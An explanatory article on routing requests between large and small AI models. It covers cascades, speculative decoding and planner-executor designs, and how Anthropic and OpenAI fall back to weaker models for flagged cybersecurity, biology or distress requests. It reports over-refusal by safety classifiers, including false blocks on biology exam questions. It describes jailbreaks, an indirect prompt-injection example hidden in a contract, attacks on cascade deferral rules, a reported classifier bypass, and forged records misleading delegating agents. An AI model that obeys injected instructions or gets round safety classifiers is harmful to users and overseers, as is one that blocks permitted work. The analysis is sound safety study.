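# The safety of routing work between large and small AI models

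## How a task is divided between large and small models

AI developers offer models in several sizes. Large models handle harder problems, while small ones are faster and much cheaper. Many products use both, reserving the large model for work that seems to need it. Four arrangements are common. A router picks a model for each request. A cascade tries the small model first and passes the request to a larger one if the answer looks weak. In speculative decoding, the small model drafts text that the large one checks. In a planner-executor system, one model plans the work and another carries it out.

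Work is divided between large and small models mainly to save money. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the prices of 12 commercial models in March 2023, when ten million tokens of input cost 20 cents on GPT-J, a small open model, and $30 on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Small models are also faster, because the hardware has to read all of a model's weights (the numbers set in training) to produce each token. For a large model, that can mean reading around a terabyte of data per word (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, *Looking back at speculative decoding*, 2024). Small models are also sometimes right where large ones are wrong. *FrugalGPT* reports that on one set of financial headlines, GPT-4 made a mistake and a given cheaper model did not for about 6% of items.

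One example request illustrates all four arrangements. Suppose a user of an office assistant attaches a contract and writes, "Summarise this contract and email the result to my client." The assistant has tools, which are programs that a model can run by writing a command in the right format. One of these tools sends email.

### Routers: choosing before an answer exists

A router reads a request and chooses which model will answer it. Microsoft's router, sold through its Foundry cloud service, is a small trained model but not a language model. It receives the full request: the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, the conversation so far and the descriptions of the available tools. It estimates how hard the request is and which model in its pool would do best, then forwards everything to that model. If the request is to summarize a contract and email the summary, the chosen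 model reads the contract afresh, writes the whole summary and sends the email.

A setting can change which model handles the same contract. Microsoft's router has a Balanced mode, the default, a Cost mode that strongly favours cheaper models, and a Quality mode that ignores price. The reply to the developer's software names the model used.

Routers learn their estimates from past results. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes RouteLLM, a router that estimates the probability that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's answer to the same question. It is trained on people's votes between pairs of answers, supplemented with comparisons judged by another language model. Other routers group similar questions, or look up how each model did on the most similar past questions.

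Choosing a model is harder in a conversation, where the meaning of a message can depend on earlier ones. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41% of chats in a collection of a million real ones had more than one turn. After a discussion of COVID symptoms, "what should I eat?" is a question about diet during illness, and a router that reads only the latest message will miss that. But if the router reads the whole history, one long earlier reply can outweigh a short new question.

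Conversation history also affects which model is cheaper, because providers store text that a model has already processed and charge less to reuse it. In the Claude Sonnet prices that Xue and colleagues cite, reused text costs 30 cents per million tokens instead of $3. Suppose Sonnet has just summarised a 50,000-token contract and the user asks a follow-up question. Rereading the contract costs 1.5 cents with Sonnet, but 5 cents with a rival model that has a list price of $1 per million tokens and hasn't processed the contract before.

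### Cascades: choosing after seeing an answer

In a cascade, every request goes to the cheapest model first. If the task is to summarize a contract, for example, the small model reads the contract and writes a summary. A deferral rule then determines whether that summary is good enough to keep. If it isn't, the request is escalated, meaning that it moves to a larger, more capable model, which starts from the beginning.

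Cascades are older than language models. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, trace them to Viola and Jones, who used one in 2001 to speed up object detection in images. FrugalGPT applied them to commercial language models in 2023. Its deferral rule is a separate small model that reads the question and answer together and scores the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. In the paper's worked example, the task was to tell from a news headline which way the price of gold was moving. The system learned to ask GPT-J first and keep its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it asked a second cheap model, J1-L, and kept that answer if the score was above 0.37. If neither answer passed, it asked GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate.

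People usually quote a larger figure from the paper, a saving of up to 98% while matching the performance of the best single model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that the two figures come from different settings of the same system, so they do not conflict. Both were measured on narrow tasks with short, checkable answers, so neither is much of a guide to tasks such as summarising a contract.

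A deferral rule can also use the small model's own confidence, which takes almost no extra computation because the model already calculates a probability for every token. Combining those probabilities into one useful score is difficult. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, showed that adding their logarithms tends to send long answers to the large model whatever their quality, while averaging them tends to over-correct and send short ones. Both methods can also hide a single doubtful word among many easy ones. A contract summary could be fluent and near-certain throughout except at the penalty figure, which is the part the client cares about. Gupta and colleagues got better results by training a rule on the spread of token probabilities, including the lowest ones.

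The average cost of a two-model cascade follows from how it runs. In the formula that Gupta and colleagues give,

E[C] = c1 + D × c2

c1 is the cost of running the small model, c2 the cost of running the large one, and D the share of requests that the rule defers. Every request pays for the small model, and the deferred ones pay for the large model on top. If c1 = 1, c2 = 20 and D = 0.25, the average is 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 6, against 20 for sending everything to the large model. With these prices the cascade saves money as long as D stays below 95%. If it deferred everything it would cost 21, slightly more than having no cascade at all. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, a 2026 paper on cheaper inference, makes the practical version of this point: small models often fail on complex tasks, and each failure sets off a full run of the large model.

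D is the number of requests the small model passes to the large model, and the quality of the answers depends on which requests those are. Rabanser and colleagues describe a worst case in which the small model passes on only the requests it would have got right, so the developer pays for the large model and the answers are no better than the small model's own. In the ideal case, the small model passes on exactly the requests it would have got wrong.

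Escalation can replace a poor summary only before it is emailed to the client, so a developer who builds this assistant as a cascade has to hold the email until the deferral rule has run. Question-answering experiments don't have this complication.

Moslem and Kelleher classify these systems by when they choose a model. A router chooses before any model has answered, so it has to predict from the request alone. A cascade can examine an actual answer, but only after the system has spent the compute to generate it and the user has waited. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) notes that a one-shot router can pick from a broad pool but can't revise its pick, while an ordinary cascade can reconsider an answer but must use the next model in line. Many production systems combine the two, using a router to make the first choice and a threshold to decide whether to escalate.

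### Speculative decoding: drafting and checking

Speculative decoding uses both models on every request, rather than choosing between them, to generate text faster. Both the small draft model and the large target model read the contract. The draft model proposes the next few tokens of the summary. The target model checks them all in a single pass, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and adds one token of its own. Then the cycle repeats. Checking five tokens together takes about as long as writing one, because the hardware spends most of its time fetching weights from memory and has spare capacity for arithmetic.

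Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times faster this way at translating and summarising. They also give a formula for the gain. If each drafted token has a chance α of acceptance and the draft model proposes γ tokens at a time, one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

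tokens. With α = 0.8 and γ = 5 that is about 3.7 tokens per pass instead of one. The total arithmetic goes up, by a factor of 1.63 in this example, since the work spent on rejected tokens is wasted. A cascade saves computation by leaving the large model out of most requests, whereas speculative decoding spends extra computation to save time.

In the original, lossless form, the acceptance rule compares the two models' probabilities so that the output has exactly the distribution the target model would have produced alone. Lossy verification relaxes the rule and accepts more of the draft to gain speed. *Speculative cascades* (Narasimhan and Menon, 2025) shows why a developer might want that. When asked who Buzz Aldrin is, the paper's small model begins its answer with "Buzz", while its large model would begin with "Edwin". Strict matching rejects the whole draft, although it is correct. The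 paper's looser rule can keep it.

Google uses the technique to speed up products with very large audiences, including AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. *A New Era of Discovery* (Matias, 2026) credits newer versions of the technique with the current speed of the Gemini 3.5 Flash model.

### Planners, executors and advisors

The last arrangement divides the task itself between a planner, which breaks it into steps, and an executor, which carries them out with tools. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the usual form, in which a strong model receives the user's goal and writes a structured plan, often a list of steps that each name the tool needed. Here the plan might be to open the attached file, summarise it and send the summary to the client's address. The executor then takes the steps one at a time.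 It can be a smaller model or, for simple steps, ordinary program code.

In this version, the planner reads the user's instruction and decides what will happen, but it may never see the contract. The executor reads the contract and sends the email. Some designs add a verifier (a person, another model or a set of fixed rules) to inspect the plan before anything runs. Others call the planner back when a step fails.

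The saving comes from running the large model rarely, perhaps once per task. In ReAct, the main alternative, one model reasons about each tool result before choosing the next action, so every action needs another call to that model. ReAct adapts more easily than a fixed plan when a step produces an unexpected result, but a developer can read a fixed plan before it runs.

Anthropic's *Advisor tool* puts a smaller model, such as Claude Sonnet, in charge of the work. This executor has the tools and can call a larger advisor model, such as Claude Opus, for guidance. The advisor reads the whole transcript so far, which in this case would include the contract, and returns a plan or a correction, typically in 400 to 700 tokens. It has no tools, so it can't send the email or stop it from being sent. The executor determines when to call the advisor, though the developer can cap the number of calls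 and, with some models, force one. If a call fails, the executor continues without advice. Anthropic recommends the arrangement for long jobs such as coding, where most steps are mechanical but a good plan is very important.

### Handing work up and handing it down

Escalation moves a request from a small model to a larger one because a person doubts that the small model's work is good enough, or a rule flags it as doubtful. Requests also move from large models to small ones, for two different reasons.

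Cost is one basis for dividing work between models. On ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan, a subscriber who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro is automatically moved to GPT-5.6 at a medium thinking level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Usage triggers this switch regardless of what the request contains.

The other reason to divide work between models is safety. A safety classifier is a model, usually small, that flags requests or outputs in a restricted category, such as help with weapons. When it flags one, the system can refuse, or it can fall back to a less capable model that could do less harm with the request. Safety can also be a reason to move a conversation to a more careful model. In September 2025, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model mid-chat when the subject turned sensitive or emotional (statement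 reposted by Simon Willison, 2025).

All of this is ordinary commercial practice, and it changes quickly. Microsoft expanded its router from two regions to 28 in 2026 and added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 models to its pool, InfoQ reported in *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026). Customers on the default settings got the new pool automatically. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's automatic router from free users and those on the $5 plan around the time of GPT-5.2, according to the news site The Decoder, which cited WIRED. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described the default as "a single auto-switching system", but by the autumn of 2026 most paying users were setting the thinking level themselves with a slider.

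### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two kinds of attack often come up in arguments about these systems. One is the jailbreak, in which the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for malware as a scene in a novel.

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user puts instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, and these divert the model from the user's task. The contract might contain an instruction in white type for any AI system to send a copy to another address. (Del Rosario and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and use "direct" for a malicious user's own instructions.) Which model reads that instruction first depends on the arrangement. A router that receives the contract's text reads it before choosing a model. In a cascade the small model reads it first,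 and with speculative decoding both models read it. In a planner-executor system it may reach only the executor, which is also the part that can send email.

The usual measure of both attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim. If 12 of 200 injected contracts get the assistant to send the copy, the rate is 6%. The rate depends heavily on how good the attempts were, how many tries each attacker had and what counted as success. In a divided system, it can also depend on which model got the request.

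Each hand-off is a possible control point, where a developer can inspect work, stop it or pass it to another model. Each hand-off also creates another path, which is a sequence of components that a request can go through before the system answers or acts. A router over three models that share a fallback model already has six paths, and some of them may run through the weakest model in the product. There is disagreement about whether such splits give developers more places to catch harmful work or move the risk to parts of the system that nobody has tested.

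## The case that routing adds control points

Companies that route requests for safety reasons argue that a hand-off between models gives them choices they wouldn't otherwise have. A developer with one model can release it, withhold it or train it to refuse certain requests. With several models, the developer can also release the strongest one but send requests for its most dangerous skill to a model that is worse at it, or send a delicate conversation to whichever model handles such conversations best. Anthropic does the first for biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI has tried both. Other ways of splitting work also add control points, such as using a planner that never reads untrusted documents, but fallback and escalation show the argument most directly.

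### Restricting one skill without withholding the model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had made generally available. Fable was good enough at research biology, and at finding and exploiting software flaws, that Anthropic expected serious attackers to want it. Anthropic had given an earlier model of this class only to selected partners, but it let everyone use Fable and put safety classifiers in front of it. When the classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Vetted users could get Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

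More than 95% of Fable sessions in Anthropic's early data involved no fallback, and in those sessions users got roughly what they would have gotten from Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Fable could simply have refused the flagged requests. Anthropic's stated reason for handing them to Opus is that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal. There is also a safety reason, which some simple arithmetic brings out. Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it makes sense if the expected benefit outweighs the expected cost of a false alarm:

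pH > (1 − p)F

H is the harm that flagging a harmful request prevents, and F is the harm that flagging a harmless one causes. The developer should flag a request when p, the probability that it is harmful, is above F / (F + H).

Suppose a dangerous answer does 100 units of harm and refusing an innocent user does 1 unit. Flagging a request is then worthwhile if the chance that it is harmful is above about 1%. If flagged requests go to an older, weaker model instead of being refused, innocent users still get a decent answer, and the harm from a false alarm might drop to 0.2 units. The weaker model may also give a malicious user some help, so suppose the fallback prevents only 80 units of harm. The threshold falls to about 0.25%, and the developer can flag requests that are four times less likely to be harmful. These numbers are invented, but they show why reducing the harm from false alarms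 can justify a more sensitive classifier. This works only if the weaker model is good enough to satisfy innocent users but of little use to malicious ones, often on very similar tasks.

In Anthropic's launch tests, Fable made no progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks while the classifiers were running. The result is good evidence that the classifiers recognise undisguised attempts, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker could do with Fable and Opus 4.8 together. Anthropic ran the test in a mode that blocks flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody was trying to get round the safeguards.

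A developer can also replace a separate classifier quickly. Three days after Fable's launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. The researchers had gotten Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable returned on 1 July.

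Anthropic regards the bypass as minor because every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The repair took less than three weeks, but during that time a gap in one classifier kept the whole model off the market, which fallback is supposed to prevent.

### From a flagged request to an answer

Suppose the office assistant from the earlier example runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and has to summarise a contract that licenses an engineered virus for gene therapy. Anthropic's classifiers run on every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that they check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, memory and material from connected services. The contract could therefore set off a fallback even if the user typed nothing about viruses.

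On Opus 5, the check has two stages, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens every request. If it flags one, a second model judges the input and output. Most requests therefore get only the first check, which takes less compute. The arrangement resembles a cascade, except that it decides whether an answer is safe rather than whether it is good.

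If the classifiers flag the request, its category determines which model takes over. The destinations below come from Anthropic's help pages and the product page for its newest public model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, released in November 2026.

| Model the user chose | Flagged for cybersecurity | Flagged for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
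| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

Cybersecurity requests go to an older model than biology requests because Anthropic sets safeguards for each subject according to a model's capability in it. Anthropic considers Opus 5 strong enough at offensive security to need a fallback of its own. In biology, it judges Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that most concern Anthropic, so Opus 5 can answer biology questions under much the same safeguards as Opus 4.8. Flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 launched, so people whose biology requests fall back now get a better model than they did in June.

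Opus 5.5 hands Opus 5 a small set of requests about building frontier language models, such as requests for low-level code for certain AI chips. On both models, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning outright, rather than passing them to another model. A competitor could use that reasoning to train a copy, a practice called distillation.

In Anthropic's own apps, Claude re-runs the flagged request on the weaker model within the same conversation. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the same steps for Fable 5 and 5.1. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may block the request too. After the switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back, which may trigger the fallback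 again because the flagged text is still in the conversation. Users can turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

Companies that reach Claude through its API, the interface for other firms' software, have to opt in to fallback. Otherwise, a flagged request returns a refusal that usually names the category. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer can let Anthropic pick the fallback model for each category or name up to three from a permitted list. The response records which model answered and where the hand-off happened. For about an hour afterwards, later requests in that conversation normally go straight to the fallback model, so the developer doesn't pay for attempts that the classifier would probably decline again. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer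 gets the refusal, so a capacity problem doesn't send a flagged request back to the stronger model.

A classifier can also fire partway through an answer. If the answer is streaming to the user, the fallback model continues from what the stronger model has already written, so the user still sees the stronger model's text from before the flag. Without streaming, the API discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts again.

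Anthropic also charges for refused requests in biology, AI development and reasoning extraction, even if the user gets no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards. It says that false alarms are rarest in those three categories. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output. Because some attacks are spread over many harmless-looking requests, Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default to look for patterns that no single check would reveal.

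### The biology block and its revision

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including ones that were almost certainly harmless. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons and was no longer sure that this was enough. In one of its tests, models of Fable's class, with no training for the task, beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The same ability is useful for gene therapy and possibly for designing dangerous viruses.

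Intent is also hard to judge in biology because legitimate work often involves dangerous material. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A skilled attacker can present a dangerous project as ordinary research.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably fine, a practice it calls a safety margin. If the classifier triggers on everything near the dangerous area, a jailbreak that shifts its output slightly will release something harmless rather than something dangerous. Under Anthropic's published boundaries for cybersecurity, the classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). They should allow debugging and other routine jobs. Anthropic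 doesn't find the lower-risk work in between, such as scanning public systems, very worrying, but still blocks it much of the time. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

False alarms affected people with ordinary questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small pseudonymous test from around the launch, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 in virology. It blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. But in the coding tool the tester used, a block produced an error message instead of a fallback, so the user didn't get the Opus answer that makes a false alarm tolerable.

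Fifteen questions per subject is too few for precise rates, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. But the figure of "less than 5% of sessions" is an average over all users, most of whom weren't asking about biology. Judging by the test, the rate for a biology student in June 2026 may have been close to 100%.

Security specialists had similar complaints, the trade publication SC Media reported. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM wrote that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post, and the security veteran Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code could trigger a block. The exam test, however, found no blocks on 15 computer-security questions, possibly because the classifier reacts more to practical work than to textbook knowledge. Fallback also kept several outside researchers from fully evaluating Fable 5, DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark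 Problems*.

Anthropic said that it had expected the false alarms, that they would frustrate people, and that the alternative was a later release for everyone. The new cybersecurity classifier that allowed Fable to return in July flagged harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic eased its restrictions on biology questions on 7 August 2026. With advice from internal and external experts, it had rewritten the rules that define what the classifier should catch, adding detailed exemptions for harmless uses. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People can now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and coursework with far fewer interruptions. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic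 says that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% figure measures the drop in fallbacks, but a developer would also want to know how many dangerous requests the new classifier lets through. Suppose the launch classifier had flagged 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the revised one flags 150. The drop is 85% whether those 150 include all ten dangerous requests or only five. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless from dual-use questions, in which case the number of missed dangerous requests need not have risen. Loosening the threshold would also have cut fallbacks, but it would have let more dangerous requests through.

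Anthropic says it verified that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate. A large drop was also easy to achieve because the launch classifier deliberately blocked nearly all biology. The revision is strong evidence that a developer can make a fallback system less annoying, but outsiders have to trust that this one stayed as safe.

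### Sending distressed users to a more careful model

OpenAI's best-known safety routing went in the other direction, towards a more capable model. In August 2025 it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that chose between a fast chat model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had picked; its main example was conversations showing signs of acute distress. Its tests had found that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

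This is the more attractive half of the case for routing, because a user who is moved by mistake still receives a capable model's answer and mainly loses time. Mistakes are bound to be common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent, which is 500 in a million. A detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else would flag 450 messages correctly and almost 10,000 by mistake. OpenAI openly accepts this trade-off and compares it to screening for a rare disease.

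When OpenAI began testing the routing in late September, people who had chosen the older GPT-4o reacted strongly to finding other models answering them. In the reply that Willison reposted, Nick Turley said that the system switched models one message at a time, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. His reply addresses the worry about losing GPT-4o for good, but not the objection that OpenAI was overriding a choice it had offered. Users also had to ask to find out about a switch. Anthropic discloses its switch better, with a notice and a label, although the switch lasts longer.

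OpenAI's figures don't separate the effect of routing from that of other changes it made at the same time. By late October, OpenAI estimated that its models gave unsatisfactory responses in mental-health-related conversations 65% to 80% less often. It had moved sensitive conversations to safer models, but on 3 October it had also updated the default model to recognise and respond to distress better, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI credits most of the measured gain to the updated model. On more than 1,000 hard test conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour 91% of the time, against 77% for its predecessor. Those tests scored each model without a router.

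In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for users on the free and $5 Go plans. Those users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected a reasoning model themselves. The reasons appear to have been commercial, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the $20 Plus plan from 7% to 24%. Reasoning models cost more to run and can take minutes to answer. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience.

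The change also ended distress routing for those users, less than three months after testing began. OpenAI defended it by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks. OpenAI's reply, as The Decoder reported it, doesn't specify which models the comparison was with. Distressed users lost nothing if GPT-5.2 Instant scored better than the reasoning models that used to take over, but they could be worse off than before if it scored better only than earlier fast models.

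Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router in December, but it is unclear whether distress routing still runs for anyone. OpenAI now directly tests how its models handle users in distress. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's October system card (a developer's safety report on a model), includes a mental-health benchmark and simulated conversations with difficult users.

That history counts against the view that routing adds control points. The distress check depended on a router that OpenAI had built to match questions with models. When the router became a commercial problem for the free product, OpenAI removed it, and the check with it. A control that costs money on every use is easier to remove than one that is part of the model. Anthropic has less commercial reason to remove its fallback, because the fallback moves work to an older model and Anthropic treats it as a condition of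 selling Fable.

### Suspicious cybersecurity work at OpenAI

OpenAI has also sent requests to weaker models. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model for its Codex tool, and for the first time treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its safety framework. It couldn't prove that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model checks whether it is harmful or high-risk. OpenAI used the results to send some high-risk traffic to less capable models and to identify accounts for investigation.

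*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports that the weaker model for Codex users was GPT-5.2 and that users were notified of the switch. OpenAI had tuned the monitor to catch as much as possible. On deliberately hard test prompts, fewer than four in ten of those it flagged belonged in the restricted categories. OpenAI acknowledged that this would sometimes block low-risk work, and that false alarms pile up in the review queue and can delay the discovery of real attackers. The system card also mentions that an attacker might break a campaign into small steps that each look low-risk, a gap OpenAI calls under-studied.

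OpenAI's current arrangement, which began with GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, holds some cybersecurity and biology requests while an extra automated check runs. The user gets the answer late if it passes, or a message that the content can't be shown if it fails. OpenAI says it may temporarily apply the check to everything from an account with many recent risky-looking requests, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. While a request is on hold, the user may be able to retry it on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't go through this check. OpenAI says the control won't switch models without telling the user.

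These extra checks now cover ChatGPT, Codex and the API, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. Users now choose whether to use the weaker model, whereas OpenAI previously sent their requests to it automatically. OpenAI's general policy still allows the older approach. When activity looks unsafe, OpenAI says it may block the output, route the prompt to a safer or less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement.

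OpenAI is stricter with the specialist models it offers for security work. As of November 2026, it rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High risk and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the level above. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that API customers can temporarily lose access to these models if their traffic looks suspicious too often. A whole organisation can lose access if it hasn't given each user a separate identifier. OpenAI may also reject individual requests from customers whose data it doesn't retain, because it can't review their past traffic. None of these measures sends the work to a weaker model. OpenAI warns that it may sometimes flag legitimate security research, and customers who need access back in less than seven days can appeal.

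The two companies' approaches have therefore diverged. Anthropic still answers most flagged requests with a weaker model and has extended the practice from Fable to its Opus line. OpenAI now mostly keeps flagged requests with the model the user chose and adds scrutiny or delay. If the first classifier flags a harmless request by mistake, holding it for another check eventually gets the user the stronger model's answer. Fallback gives an answer sooner, and it keeps a harmful request away from the stronger model even when a more careful second check would have wrongly cleared it. Neither company has published a comparison of the two methods.

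### Letting verified users through

A security professional testing a client's network may make the same requests as a criminal. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that "Find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from either. No classifier can tell which from the words alone, so both companies also look at who is asking. Supporters of routing see this as one of its best features, because a developer can keep the default strict and relax it for particular people without training a separate model for them.

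OpenAI opened its programme in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Any logged-in user could use the model's security skills at first, but people who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity to keep them. OpenAI says the programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue approval covers only a named person or service, project, model and product. Red gives access to specialist models and needs a separate approval.

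Anthropic has separate programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. Security teams can now apply for advanced capabilities on Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several other models, and life-science organisations can apply for versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biology safeguards. These programmes are Anthropic's main answer to researchers who complain that they can't use its best public model for their work because Fable hands their questions to Opus 5.

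Verification also lets approved users bypass the strictest classifiers, so its safety depends on the vetting. OpenAI's February system card lists several ways the vetting could fail. A bad actor might pass the checks, the outside firm that verifies identities might make a mistake, or someone OpenAI had banned might return under another name. For this reason, OpenAI keeps monitoring approved users and can withdraw their access if they repeatedly ask for clearly harmful help.

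## The case that routing hides risk, and the case that it changes little

Anthropic's fallback and OpenAI's distress routing move requests for safety reasons, but most routing exists to save money. It sends a request to a weaker model whenever the request looks easy enough. Some researchers argue that a system built this way is about as safe as its weakest model, and that developers can miss this in ordinary tests.

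### Why the weakest model could set the limit

*When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) argues that a cascade is limited by its weakest parts. If the deferral rule accepts the small model's answer, the better models "never have a chance to respond".

The deferral rule can also be vulnerable, since it is often a small model itself. An attacker can try to make it accept bad answers, which keeps requests on the small model, or reject good ones, which runs up the developer's bill. Sun and colleagues attacked a range of cascades, making answers less accurate, processing more expensive and jailbreaks more successful. But they concede that the parts of a cascade can often correct one another, so an attack on only one part may achieve little. A harmful answer from the small model gets through only if the small model writes it and the deferral rule accepts it.

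In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) make a similar claim about delegation, where a strong model hands part of its work to a cheaper one. They tested two commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and modified them only to make them delegate. The tools had to answer questions about 180 invented facts from a store of files. Wang and Mannby planted a forged record next to each genuine one. A careful reader could spot the forgery because it was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a standard reference line.

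One forgery was a note, supposedly from a senior archivist, saying that the genuine record had been misread. When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, the note misled it on 1 of 180 facts. When it had to rely on a report from the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the system got 20 wrong, close to the 22 that Haiku got wrong alone. In Codex, the strong model made no errors when it worked alone and 44 when it delegated, while the weaker model made 58 alone.

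In the same experiments, however, when Wang and Mannby planted five forged documents per fact, Haiku alone got 136 facts wrong and the combined system got 75 wrong, so the system was much safer than its weakest part. With a different forgery, Codex's strong model got 172 facts wrong on its own, so delegation could add few errors. Delegating to a weak model adds risk when the strong model would have detected a problem that the weak one misses.

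### Failures that nobody notices

A router can also break without an attacker. Shortly after GPT-5's launch in August 2025, the router in ChatGPT stopped working for part of a day, and some questions that needed the reasoning model didn't reach it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). OpenAI began testing its distress routing the following month, and the same fault then would presumably have left distressed users with the fast model.

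ChatGPT's users complained quickly because the answers were obviously worse. Anthropic had a less obvious failure that month, when a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour (InfoQ, 2025). The error sent requests to the wrong servers, not to a smaller model. But Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice this and two other faults internally, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) describe the router as a control plane, a part that directs the others and needs protection of its own. They warn that current monitoring frameworks leave out the routing data that would reveal a silent switch to a weaker model.

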